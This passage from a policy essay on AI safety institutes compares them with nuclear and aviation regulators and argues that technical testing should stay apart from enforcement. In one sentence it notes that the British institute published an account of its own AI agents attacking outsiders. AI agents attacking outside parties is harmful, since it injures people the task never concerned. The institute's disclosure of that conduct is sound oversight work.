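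| Role of the Network | None | Make methods and results comparable | None in the announcement |
| Missing AI powers | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | United States, China, India | No country has signed, but both the United States and China are in the G20 |

Canada is the only Network member that signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration. The United States and South Korea are on neither the Call's launch list nor the Dutch list for the Paris Declaration. The Network's ten members therefore agree on how to test models but are far from agreeing on what should happen after a bad result.

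The Compact has the best chance of reaching both the United States and China, since both are in the G20. But the G20 works by consensus. Its latest agreement on technology, which ministers from all its members endorsed in September, recommends new regulation only for novel considerations and otherwise favours existing rules for each sector, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Britain could argue that AI capable of improving itself is novel, but a text that every member accepts will probably be vaguer than the Paris Declaration. Two members of the Network, Kenya and Singapore, are outside the G20 and would have no vote on the text.

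Britain is also building ties with individual countries. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out plans for exchanges between the British institute and AI Norway on testing methods and the risks of advanced models, but creates no legal obligations. Such agreements are quick to make and can spread good practice beyond the Network, but they give a foreign partner no more power over a developer than Britain has.

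### Why a technical network should stay apart from an enforcing body

If governments create an international AI authority, they could give its powers to the Network, which already has testers and common methods. That would save money and avoid a second set of meetings. The IAEA, which combines safety advice with safeguards, is a precedent. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, treats building scientific consensus and enforcing standards as different functions, but leaves open whether one organisation should perform several such functions under a dual mandate like the IAEA's.

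For now, at least, the Network's work on testing is better kept separate from any power to restrict sales. The United States is a member, and its officials can compare test methods with foreign institutes without accepting any limit on American companies. If the Network could restrict sales, the United States would have a strong reason to leave, and the other members would lose a testing partner whose government influences access to most frontier models.

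Enforcement powers would also make institutes and developers less candid. The British institute published an account of its own agents' attacks on outsiders, and Singapore let two partners trace the fault in its scores. Institutes will be slower to admit mistakes if they can lose a certificate for doing so. A developer that volunteers a model for testing will also be more careful about what it shows if the same testers can keep it out of a market. The EU AI Office, which can fine developers, already faces this problem.

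Enforcement would also attract political pressure. Canada's aviation authority approved Gulfstream's jets within weeks of an American tariff threat, and in September 2026 a White House request was apparently enough to keep a model from British testers. An institute whose results block sales will face more such requests. *Safer together*, an essay written by researchers at the think tank The Future Society before the Network's first meeting, recommends working with the UN selectively to protect the institutes' independence and technical focus. It also warns that a secretariat inside a large international organisation could be slow to respond to new risks and make it harder for developers to give access.

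The arrangement around INPO, which separates technical review from legal power, suits AI better for now. INPO reviews the plants and the insurer sets the premiums, while the NRC can read INPO's reports at the plant and decides for itself whether to act. Critics can say that separation produces reports nobody acts on, and INPO's years of criticism at Peach Bottom are a good example. EASA's success suggests that combining technical work with legal power can end long disagreements, but EASA had a legislature behind it and members that had already accepted common laws.

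The Network could publish its findings. The EU AI Office, a ministry buying AI systems or a future UN body could then use them as evidence, and each would be responsible for its own decisions. Developers and governments would have a short time to correct factual errors, but no right to block publication.

Formal separation does not guarantee that the Network stays advisory. In January 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. By the end of March, Japan and South Korea had stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, although ICAO had not ordered this. In December, the FAA lowered Thailand's safety rating to Category 2, where it stayed until 2025. The EU reviewed much the same problem but banned no Thai airline. ICAO's finding had very large effects, but each government still chose its own response and had to defend it.

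The Network's findings could gain the same weight if ministries wrote them into contracts or the EU relied on them to enforce the AI Act. Countries outside the Network would then be affected by tests they had no part in designing. Before that happens, the members should settle how a country can join, comment on a method and challenge a result, because the governments and companies that benefit from the first decisions will have reasons to resist later changes to the rules.
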